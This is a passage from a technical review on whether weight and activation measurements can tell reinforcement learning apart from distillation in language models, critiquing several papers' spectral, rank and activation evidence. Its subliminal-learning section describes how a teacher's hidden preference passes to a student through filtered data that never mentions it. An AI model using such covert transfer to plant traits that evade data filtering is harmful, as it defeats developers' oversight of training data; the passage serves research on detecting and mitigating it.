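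*ISO* measures the angle between each singular direction before training and the direction of the same rank afterward. The angles were small after RL, while many were close to a right angle after SFT. The paper treats this only as a rough check, because directions with nearly equal singular values can swap ranks or blend together without any important change in the matrix. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are also almost always close to a right angle.

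The two models in the 14B comparison started from the same weights but differ in their data, objective and optimiser settings, so the result shows only that one distillation run produced a change that one RL run did not. We need many more training runs to see whether this holds more widely.

### Twelve training histories

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examine 12 post-training chains with 29 separate training stages, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that the spectrum does not cleanly separate SFT from RL.

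They divide each update into three orthogonal parts, so the energies of the parts add up to the total. "Reshaping" is the diagonal of $U_0^{\top} \Delta W V_0$, which is the part that $\kappa$ measures. "Rotation" is everything off the diagonal. "Routing" is whatever lies outside the old singular directions, and it exists only in non-square matrices, since a square matrix has a full set of directions on both sides. The balance between rotation and routing depends mostly on the shapes of a model's matrices. In the OLMo 2 7B chain, for example, routing held about 26% of the energy after SFT, after preference training and after RL.

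This table shows some of their stages. Relative size is $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W_0 \rVert_F$. The largest shift is the biggest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the top singular value, averaged over matrices.

| Finished model | Training | Relative size | Largest shift | Diagonal share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | SFT, mathematics | 0.006 | 0.04% | 0.000 |
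| Llama-3-8b-sft-mixture | SFT, general | 0.019 | 0.08% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | SFT, general | 0.073 | 0.62% | 0.000 |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | SFT, reasoning | 0.189 | 1.60% | 0.005 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT (distillation) | 0.192 | 7.92% | 0.204 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT | SFT, reasoning | 0.248 | 5.05% | 0.003 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT, reasoning | 0.290 | 8.63% | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero | RL from base | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.000 |
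| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero | RL from base | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.000 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL from base | 0.002 | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RAFT-Zero | SFT on own filtered answers | 0.005 | 0.02% | 0.000 |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-SFT | SFT, reasoning | 0.084 | 1.29% | 0.011 |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL from base | 0.0825 | 1.29% | 0.011 |
| SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B | RL from base | 0.081 | 1.29% | 0.033 |

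The lightest SFT run measures 0.006, close to the from-base runs that Qi and colleagues class as RL, which mostly measure between 0.001 and 0.005. The 0.005 run used RAFT, in which a model generates answers and then does SFT on the best ones, so this report does not count it as direct RL. The other from-base RL updates measure 0.001 or 0.002, leaving aside for now the last three rows, which have a separate problem. But the RL stages that followed an SFT stage measure from 0.001 to 0.005, so the gap between the lightest SFT and the heaviest RL is still small.

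Qi and colleagues also tested what each part of an update does by adding some parts back to the starting weights, leaving others out, and measuring average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The full update had improved accuracy by at least one point in 25 stages. In 24 of those, leaving out the diagonal lowered accuracy by no more than 4.3 points.

The exception was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where leaving out the diagonal part lowered accuracy by 20.3 points, from 49.2% to 28.9%, which is below the 31.3% the model scored before distillation. The damaged model kept reconsidering and often gave no final answer, and its use of the word "wait" rose from 46 to 172 times per answer. Removing a random component of equal energy lowered accuracy by only 5 points, so the loss came from the particular direction removed. In Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, which also has a large diagonal part, leaving out the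 diagonal lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 for a random component. Training can therefore cause a large spectral change that the model's new abilities don't depend on.

The spectral mark of distillation should stay visible after a developer adds RL to a distilled model. The RL stages in these chains were 0.4% to 17% of the size of the SFT stages before them, and their rotations were almost at right angles to the earlier ones. So, as with the weight counts, subtracting the original base model leaves nearly all distillation, and the later RL is too small to see in the result.

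### How far the two papers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from units. The diagonal share in *GRRR* is $\kappa$ divided by the longer side of the matrix, reported to three decimal places. In a matrix 4,096 wide, a random update has a share of 0.00024, which rounds to 0.000. OLMo 3's SFT stage has a share of 0.003, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of roughly 10 or more. Qi and colleagues call shares of this size indistinguishable from RL, but the share for the OLMo 3 training that followed, a mix of preference training and RL, rounds to 0.000. DeepSeekMath's SFT stage, at 0.007, is also well above its RL stage, at 0.000.

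The papers also compare spectra differently. Qi and colleagues treat the old and new singular values as two vectors and conclude that the spectrum is unchanged, because the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.9999 at every stage. But a cosine ignores scale, so if training halved every singular value, the cosine would still be 1, while $\delta$ would be 0.5. A cosine of 0.99993, their figure for Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, also allows a change in the spectrum's shape of about 1.2% of the vector's length. That is close to the 0.01 that *ISO* calls a large change, and about 2,000 times the distance it reports for RL on the 14B model.

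*ISO* and *GRRR* agree on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the only distillation both papers measured. *ISO* reports a $\kappa$ between 89 and 1,364 for it, and *GRRR* finds that it has the largest diagonal share of any stage. Only Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT also has a large share, and Qi and colleagues describe both runs as aggressive distillation.

Some of the disagreement is real. Five of the 11 SFT stages have a diagonal share that prints as 0.000, so their $\kappa$ may be close to 1. In the MiMo chain, the share is 0.005 for both the SFT stage and the RL stage after it. RL from the base model gives 0.002, several times the random level. The MiMo and OLMo 3 SFT stages used reasoning data and made updates as large as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's, but their diagonal shares were 40 to 70 times smaller. A high $\kappa$ is therefore good evidence of a heavy supervised stage, but a low $\kappa$ does not rule out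 even a large SFT stage on reasoning traces.

### Subtracting the wrong checkpoint

*GRRR* compares the two UniReason models, one trained by SFT and one by RL on similar mathematics data. The cosine between their rotations was 0.982, whereas no other pair trained separately from a shared base exceeded 0.146. Their updates were also almost the same size. Qi and colleagues conclude that when data and compute are equal, the choice between SFT and RL has almost no effect on where the weights end up. If that were right, no test of direction could distinguish the two methods.

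More likely, they subtracted the wrong starting checkpoint. They measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already post-trained. The model cards for the two published SFT versions, ReasoningTransferability's *UniReason Qwen3 14B think SFT* (2025) and *UniReason Qwen3 14B no think SFT* (2025), list Qwen3-14B-Base as the base model. For the RL version, ReasoningTransferability gives the base model only as "qwen3-14b", which could mean either model.

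The weight counts in the previous section show that the RL model almost certainly started from Qwen3-14B-Base. *The Path Not Taken* found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights were identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 1% apart, so most of these matches could not have occurred by chance if the model had started from a checkpoint that differed from Qwen3-14B-Base by about 8%.

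Subtracting the wrong reference, Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-14B-Base, would also produce the numbers in the table. Let $D$ be the change that Alibaba's own post-training made to Qwen3-14B-Base, and let $S$ and $R$ be the true SFT and RL updates. Subtracting Qwen3-14B gives $S - D$ for one model and $R - D$ for the other. If $D$ is much larger than $S$ and $R$, both results are mostly $-D$ and look alike whatever the training did. If $R$ is negligible and $S$ is perpendicular to $D$, the cosine between the two measured updates should equal the ratio of their sizes. That ratio is 0.0825/0.084, or 0.982, which matches the reported cosine. The true SFT update would then have a relative size of about 0.016, similar to other light SFT runs. This is an inference, and it applies whole-model sizes to a cosine that Qi and colleagues computed matrix by matrix, but it explains the near-identical updates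 without any special effect of matched data.

The SkyRL-Agent row looks suspicious for the same reason. *GRRR* lists it as RL directly from Qwen3-8B-Base, but its update is 40 to 80 times as large as those of the other direct RL runs from a base model, and its relative size and largest shift almost match those of the UniReason models. If its developers started from the post-trained Qwen3-8B, the subtraction would have included Alibaba's post-training here too. The similar numbers don't prove this, and an unusually aggressive RL run could also explain them. Without these rows, no RL stage in *GRRR* has a diagonal share above 0.005.

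*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) documents a more extreme case. The released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine of 0.00 with the main released base model, so their weights are unrelated. The actual parent appears to be the last checkpoint of a mid-training run the developers published separately, which has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT version. Yet the difference between the unrelated models looked like a fine-tuning update on one measure of how concentrated an update is. It scored 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the true SFT update and 0.336 for random noise.

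Checking the cosine between the two sets of weights, as Altaf does, would catch the OLMo error but not the UniReason one, because a difference 8% as large as the reference weights can still leave a cosine of about 0.997. An inspector should instead compare the finished model with every plausible parent, including each post-trained version, and look for the one with the smallest difference and the most identical weights. This works well for RL but less well for a long distillation run, after which almost no weights still match those of any candidate.

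### Weight decay

Something other than size must explain why OLMo 3 and MiMo's SFT stages changed the spectrum so much less than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's. It could be weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing. Neither paper tests this, so what follows is inference.

At each step, weight decay in the usual optimiser multiplies a matrix by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay setting. If nothing else changes the weights, a long run turns $W_0$ into $(1-c)W_0$ for some fraction $c$. The update is then $-cW_0$, which is diagonal in the singular directions of $W_0$ and gives $\delta = c$ and the highest possible $\kappa$. Shrinkage alone would therefore look like extreme distillation, even though the model had learned nothing from a teacher.

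The amount of shrinkage depends on the training recipe. With weight decay set to 0.1, a supervised run of 30,000 steps at an average learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ would shrink the weights by about 8.6%, while an RL run of 1,000 steps at $1 \times 10^{-6}$ would shrink them by 0.01%. Most of the RL run's shrinkage would also be lost in the saved file, because a bfloat16 weight has to move by about 0.2% or more before its stored value changes. The same decay setting could therefore strongly affect the spectrum of a distilled model's weights while barely changing that of an RL model.

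Some of the published results fit this explanation. *ISO* describes the spectrum of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as contracting, and Qi and colleagues report that large diagonal changes mostly rescale all the singular values by a similar factor. Decay alone does not fit the 14B model, because it would shrink every matrix by the same fraction, whereas the spectral distance was about 0.4 in the attention output matrices and 0.01 in most others. Learning could have reversed the shrinkage in only some matrices, but then decay would not be the only cause of the pattern. The 20-point loss in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B doesn't settle the question, since the rest of the network learned alongside the shrunken weights and might fail if someone restored their old scale.

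An inspector can remove the uniform part of the shrinkage by finding the value of $c$ for which $-cW_0$ best matches the update, subtracting that term, and computing $\kappa$ again on what is left. If $\kappa$ drops to near 1, the mark came from a change of scale, which any long run with a high learning rate and some decay might cause, including SFT on text that people wrote. If $\kappa$ stays in the hundreds, the update must have changed the singular values unevenly, which uniform shrinkage cannot do. Repeating one distillation run with decay switched off would be a better experiment.

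### Rank and random noise

We know what value $\kappa$ takes for random updates, so we could see that RL's stable spectrum meant less than it seemed. Rank, the other common summary of an update's directions, is usually reported without such a baseline. The previous section reported that RL updates are "nearly full rank", at more than 99% of the maximum. Altaf shows that random noise has about as high a rank, so we learn little about RL from this finding.

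Altaf fine-tuned two small models, with 360 and 500 million parameters, and compared the rank of the updates with that of random matrices of the same shape, using several measures. One measure counts the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. On the 500-million-parameter model, an SFT update reached 97.3% of the maximum by this measure, and a random matrix reached 99.6%. Another measure, stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank of the same SFT update was 4.5 times lower than that of a random matrix. The two results are compatible because a fine-tuning update has a few large singular values and many small ones, and the first measure mostly counts the small ones.

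Stable rank is more informative, but it doesn't seem to identify what the model learned or how. Updates from instruction examples, Wikipedia articles and Python code had similar values. Wikipedia text with shuffled words gave the most concentrated update. Preference training gave nearly the same value with real labels as with half of them swapped at random. Altaf did not run RL. The public OLMo 2 1B models include an RL stage, but its update was so small that much of the apparent rank may come from bfloat16 rounding.

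Qi and colleagues found that the effective rank of the weights hardly changes in post-training, and took this as a sign that training re-routes existing features without adding many new ones. But Altaf added a random update of the same size as a real one and found that the effective rank barely moved either, even when accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%. We should therefore expect almost any small update, including one that ruins the model, to leave the effective rank and spectrum of the whole matrix nearly unchanged.

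### Activations

Activations show a similar contrast. Tsatsos reported that their cosine similarity with the base models' activations was at least 0.9998 after RL and 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. The RL models' activations differed from the base models' by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their length.

Tsatsos used this preliminary run only to explain why the main study left RL out. The RL checkpoints came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection, and for one of the four bases the record does not show which of three releases the run used. The models had changed so little that, according to Tsatsos, no conclusion about RL in general can be drawn from them. The comparison did not match the amount of training, so the result may only reflect the difference in update size already seen in the weights. The prompts were also short questions about safe and unsafe requests, and a model trained by RL on mathematics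 might differ more from its base while working through a mathematics problem.

The main study shows that a large change in activations isn't specific to distillation. Tsatsos took the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts in each base model and measured how far later training turned it. Distillation turned it by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. Ordinary instruction tuning by the models' developers turned it by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees, so the ranges overlap. Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts, which suggests that it shifts activations generally and doesn't particularly affect how the model represents harm. In the preliminary run, RL turned the models' safety directions by less than three degrees (a cosine of at least 0.999 with the originals).

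Comparing activations also requires a noise baseline, because training the same model twice with the same recipe gives different results. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features chosen from thousands, and recorded which pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, tend to be active together. They kept the 10,000 most strongly linked pairs for each model and compared these sets between models, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical sets) to 1 (no overlap).

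For Qwen3-1.7B, a light SFT run on function-calling examples moved the links by 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model. Repeat runs that differed only in random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The difference between two runs of the same recipe was therefore more than half the size of the apparent effect of SFT, though that effect was still clearly larger. The result held on Llama-3.1-8B, with distances of about 0.045 from the base and at most 0.026 between repeats.

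Chen and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model by RL, using GRPO for 100 to 300 steps. The model improved at its task, but its distance from the base model (0.034 to 0.039) was about the same as the distance between repeat runs (0.035 to 0.039). They treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as proof that there was none. The contrast with SFT is still interesting because the SFT runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, here with only 0.37% as many parameters as the model, while GRPO could change every weight. The number of weights that training can change is evidently a poor guide to how far it moves the activations.

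Their results also show the risk of inferring RL from a single checkpoint. In the GRPO-trained model, a few features received a very large share of the links' total strength, but the base model had the same pattern, with 1% of the active features receiving 42.7% of the total. Someone without the base model might mistake this pattern for an effect of RL. The distances also shifted when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the links on a different type of graphics processor, by about as much as the difference between two repeat runs.

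Repeat runs would be hard for an inspector to get, because they require the developer's recipe and enough computing power to train the model again. They also give limited statistical assurance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the null hypothesis is that the base model is just another run, $k$ repeats cannot guarantee a false-alarm probability below $1/(k+1)$, however large the measured effect. With four repeats that limit is one in five, and reaching one in twenty would take nineteen.

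## Training recipes that fall between the two

Whether a developer used RL or distillation combines three questions: where the training text comes from, whether a reward affects the update, and whether a teacher's probabilities affect it. Direct RL and plain distillation differ on the first two. Neither uses a teacher's probabilities, since plain distillation trains the student only on the tokens the teacher generated. Developers also use most of the other combinations.

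| Recipe | Who writes the training text | Does a reward enter? | Do a teacher's probabilities enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | The model, as it trains | Yes, throughout | No |
| Plain distillation | A teacher | At most as a filter | No |
| Distillation on probabilities | A teacher | No | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | The model, once or in rounds | As a filter | No |
| Offline RL on teacher traces | A teacher | Yes, as a weight on each finished trace | No |
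| On-policy distillation | The student, as it trains | No | Yes |
| Self-distillation | The model, as it trains | Not as a score, but the teacher copy may see a correct solution or feedback | Yes, from a copy of the model with extra information |
| Distilled RL | The student, as it trains | Yes | Yes, as weights on the tokens of good answers |

The last row comes from *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026). The method scores the student's answers as in ordinary RL, but in a good answer, tokens with a higher probability under the teacher than under the student get a larger share of the credit. It doesn't weight bad answers this way, because that would penalize such tokens the most.

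### Different objectives on the same traces

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared several of these recipes on one model. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and used a program to mark the answers right or wrong. They then trained copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on these solutions with six different objectives. They also trained the model with online GRPO, the usual kind, in which the model writes its own answers. Every run used rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices only, so each update was a product $BA$ of two thin matrices.

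| Objective | Who wrote the text | Use of the reward | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT (SFT on correct traces only) | Teacher | Filter | 0.977 |
| RIFT (SFT with reward weights) | Teacher | Weight on each trace | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Teacher | Advantage within each group | about 0.74 |
| DFT (SFT with token weights) | Teacher | None | 0.572 |
| DPO | Teacher | Right answer preferred to wrong | about 0.06 |
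| Online GRPO | The model itself | Advantage within each group | 0.025 |

Filtering by reward hardly changed the direction of the update. Offline GRPO turned it by about 42 degrees, while online GRPO turned it by almost 90 degrees and produced an update with about a tenth of the norm (0.30 versus 2.84). So the direction depended more on where the text came from than on whether a reward was used. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that the offline methods produce updates in similar directions partly because they train on the same fixed traces.

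DPO doesn't fit this reading well, because it used the teacher's text and its update was still almost orthogonal to SFT's. It makes one of the teacher's answers more likely and another less likely, so its effects on what the two share, including the teacher's style, should mostly cancel. Offline GRPO cancels some of these effects too, because it gives a wrong answer in a mixed group a negative weight. The update's direction may therefore depend on whether training makes the teacher's text more likely overall. DFT fits this explanation better than one based only on who wrote the text. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token, which weakens the pull towards unfamiliar text. This turned the update further from SFT's than any reward-based method on the teacher's traces except DPO. But the DPO run also used a learning rate ten times lower and only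 about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 traces for the other offline methods, so its result has several possible causes.

The small number of pairs also raises a doubt about the 0.977. Each pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and getting only 1,800 pairs from 40,000 problems suggests that few problems had both. If most of the traces were correct, the filter removed little, and SFT and RFT trained on nearly the same text.

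Two SFT runs that differed only in random seed had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. LoRA starts from a random $A$, which largely fixes the input directions the update uses. The main output directions still agreed, with a cosine of 0.99. The high cosines in the table therefore come partly from a shared seed, and an inspector who repeated a developer's exact LoRA recipe with another seed might find a cosine below 0.1.

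A tenfold change in learning rate also changed the direction of the SFT update, giving a cosine of about 0.55 between the two updates. That change is too small to explain the cosine of 0.025 by itself, but the learning rate also affects the comparison of norms. Nikolich and colleagues report the online run's learning rate as $1 \times 10^{-6}$ in one place, $10 \times 10^{-6}$ in another, and elsewhere as the same as SFT's, which was $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

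The biggest problem is that online GRPO may have learned very little. The original model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 93.7% after online GRPO and 87.6% after SFT, so the comparison is between an update that barely affected the model and one that damaged it. A second online method, DAPO, had a cosine of −0.16 with online GRPO, although the two share an author, a reward and most of their algorithm. A near-zero cosine with SFT shows that a run did not simply imitate the SFT traces, but it does not show that the run used RL.

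### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation keeps the teacher but has the student write the text. One round works as follows.

1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that response.
3. The training software measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. It changes the student's weights to reduce the distance, then samples new responses from the changed model.

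The usual measure of distance is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's choices. The forward KL divergence averages over the teacher's. For a position with possible tokens $v$,

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}.$$

The difference is large for tokens the student hardly uses. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the student gives the second only 0.1%. The gradient formulas that Piskorz and colleagues derive give an upward push on the second token's raw score of 0.499 under forward KL, but only about 0.007 under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore pulls the student strongly towards unfamiliar text, as plain distillation does, while reverse KL mostly adjusts choices the student already makes.

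Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher model to reason in Spanish and trained students on its probabilities. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while every other combination of text source and divergence made students switch almost completely to Spanish. The exception probably arose because even the Spanish-prompted teacher gives high probability to more English after an English opening. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on a skill without the stylistic habits that might identify the teacher.

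Reverse KL also makes the method look like RL on paper. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* shows that its gradient at a given position is

$$\nabla D_{\text{reverse}} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v) \right].$$

Reducing this distance is the same as following the RL gradient with $\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_\theta(v)$ as the score for each token. Developers can therefore run on-policy distillation with RL software by replacing the reward with the teacher's log-probabilities.

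According to *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Qwen3 uses the method to pass abilities from large models to small ones. MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and MiniCPM5 use it to combine separately trained specialists into one model, and GLM-5 uses it to recover abilities that faded during earlier stages of post-training. Calling any of these released models simply "RL" or "distilled" would omit an important part of how it was trained.

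### What on-policy distillation does to the weights

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* compares several ways of training the same starting checkpoint, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepScaleR and JustRL are both RL-trained versions of that model. The paper used each as a teacher for a fresh copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, once by on-policy distillation and once by SFT on the teacher's written answers. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

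| Starting checkpoint | Training | Size relative to the weights | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.073% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.049% | 83.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.828% | 26.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL (JustRL) | 0.497% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.117% | 69.8% |
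| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.719% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | RL | not given | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | On-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B | not given | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | not given | 8.1% |

(*The Path Not Taken* gave 53.8% for DeepScaleR, not 77.9%. The released DeepScaleR file holds 32-bit numbers, and *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* rounds them to bfloat16 before comparing, which probably explains the gap.)

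The weight changes from on-policy distillation fall within the range of RL in both size and sparsity. On-policy distillation also changes the singular values very little. In the DeepScaleR comparison, the spectrum moved by about 0.000014 of its length under on-policy distillation, 0.00002 under RL and 0.00018 under SFT. An investigator using the tests from the last two sections would have trouble telling on-policy distillation from RL.

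The contrast with SFT is less reliable because the learning rates differ. Both papers ran SFT at $10^{-5}$ and on-policy distillation at $10^{-6}$, and the SFT runs on DeepScaleR's and JustRL's answers also made three passes over their data instead of one. When Piskorz and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, who wrote the training text made little difference to sparsity. Shen and colleagues' comparison of RL with on-policy distillation is cleaner because both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same learning rate. On-policy distillation changed nearly half of the weights and RL less than a quarter, even though distillation ran for about 300 steps and RL for about 1,000.

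That is the reverse of the DeepScaleR result, where on-policy distillation changed slightly fewer weights than RL. The choice of teacher could explain part of the difference. DeepScaleR is closely related to its student, while Qwen3-32B is a larger, separate model whose probabilities may pull the student more steadily in one direction. The choice of teacher can't explain all of it, because a 1.7-billion-parameter student kept 79.0% of its weights unchanged when it learned from a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

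Shen and colleagues also tested which part of the recipe shapes the update. Stable rank, their measure of how concentrated an update is, stayed the same when the student trained on text it had not just written, but changed when they replaced enough of the teacher's signal with an ordinary reward. This result and Nikolich and colleagues' finding that who wrote the training text matters most can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because two orthogonal updates can have the same stable rank. The text's writer may affect an update's direction, while the objective may affect how concentrated it is.

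*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports a test that separated on-policy distillation from SFT. The test kept only the strongest 1% of each update's singular directions and scaled them up to the full update's norm. The on-policy student then scored 41.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.4% for the full update and 29.2% before training. The SFT student fell from 38.3% to 1.7%. Scaling may account for much of this drop, because the SFT update was already 17 times larger and had less of its energy in those directions, so the test magnified them more. Repeating the test without scaling, or on updates of equal size, would show whether it is useful for identifying a training method.

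In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that receives more information. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* describes two versions. In OPSD, the copy receives a verified solution, while the student receives only the question and learns to match the copy's probabilities on text the student generated. In SDPO, the copy receives either feedback from the environment, such as an error message, or one of the model's successful attempts. The success or failure of the model's own actions can thus guide its training without becoming a numerical score, so whether this counts as RL depends on the definition. The paper's one measured OPSD update had a relative size of 0.173% and left 63.7% of the weights unchanged, again within the range of RL.

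### Subliminal learning

If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, imitating the teacher could also make their weights alike. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Subliminal Learning*. They found that a teacher can pass its preference for some animal to a student through data that never mentions the animal, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). *Subliminal Learning* also proves a theorem that helps explain why.

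The core of the argument is short. Teacher and student both start at weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever prompts the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step, with step size $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference, it moves by

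$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^\top \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, even if the prompts are unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on some loss, then to first order the student's step does not raise that loss, and normally lowers it.

The theorem assumes the same initial weights, small weight changes and a single student step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, with no guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher is far from its initial weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same sign for a network with two separate outputs, and notes that the exact symmetry breaks over many steps, though part of the alignment survives. The theorem also uses the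 teacher's full outputs, which sampled text reveals only on average, and it does not determine how large the shared component is.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its thirteen outputs. The student started from the same weights and trained only to match the teacher's other three outputs, on images of random noise. It still reached 55% accuracy on digits, where chance is 10%. At each step, they compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, but this small, persistent alignment was enough to teach the skill. When they removed the shared component whenever it was positive, accuracy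 fell to 10%, while the match on the three outputs was essentially unchanged.

The effect is less dependable with language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output containing anything else. They fine-tuned a student from the same base model on 10,000 of these lists and asked for its favourite animal. The share of answers naming wolves, when that was the teacher's animal, rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 LoRA, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the evaluation used a different system prompt from the training.

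Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small base model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. They also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. When both started from the same checkpoint, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models shared only their random weights from before pretraining and saw the pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When the random weights differed too, they were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer fails between different models because they represent concepts differently. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such transfer is usually much weaker rather than absent.

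Reasoning traces are closer to the case here. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students on correct mathematics solutions from a teacher that shared their base model and had a favourite animal, after removing any solution that mentioned the animal. The students' probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models, while it fell slightly for students of an unbiased teacher. Most of the average increase came from Gemma-3-4B, which rose by 13.3 points, while the other four models rose by 0.3 to 1.1.

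### Distilling an RL teacher into its own base model

The theorem suggests that a student might arrive at its teacher's RL update without any RL of its own. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) studies the case where the teacher was trained by RL from a base model and the student starts from that same base. The paper says this case arises when developers distil an RL-trained model back into its base or merge several RL-trained specialists that share a base.

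With on-policy distillation, the two kinds of training can even have the same objective. Suppose the RL run maximised the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model $\pi_B$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is a teacher with $\pi_T(y) = \pi_B(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the KL divergence over whole responses gives

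$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_B) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_T).$$

The left side is the objective the RL run maximised, and the right side is largest when the student matches the teacher. A student that starts from $\pi_B$ and follows this gradient therefore begins in the same direction as the RL run, even though it receives no reward. Real training only approximates this, because RL seldom reaches the optimum and often has no penalty, and on-policy distillation usually ignores how one token affects the distances at later positions.

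The DeepScaleR experiment tests the idea directly, because the teacher and student started from the same checkpoint. Of the weights that on-policy distillation changed, 67.5% had also changed in the teacher's RL run, about three times the share expected by chance. However, students of DeepScaleR and of JustRL also overlapped with each other at 2.6 times the chance level, so much of the agreement may come from the starting checkpoint. The overlap also ignores whether a weight moved up or down, so the cosine between the student's update and the teacher's RL update would be a better test.

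JustRL shows that a student's weight update can differ greatly from its teacher's. The RL run made a large, dense change, while the update from on-policy distillation was less than a quarter of its size and left twice as many weights unchanged. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It left the weight matrices unchanged and trained only one steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations) for each controlled layer. On-policy distillation from an RL teacher still recovered more than 85% of the gain from RL.

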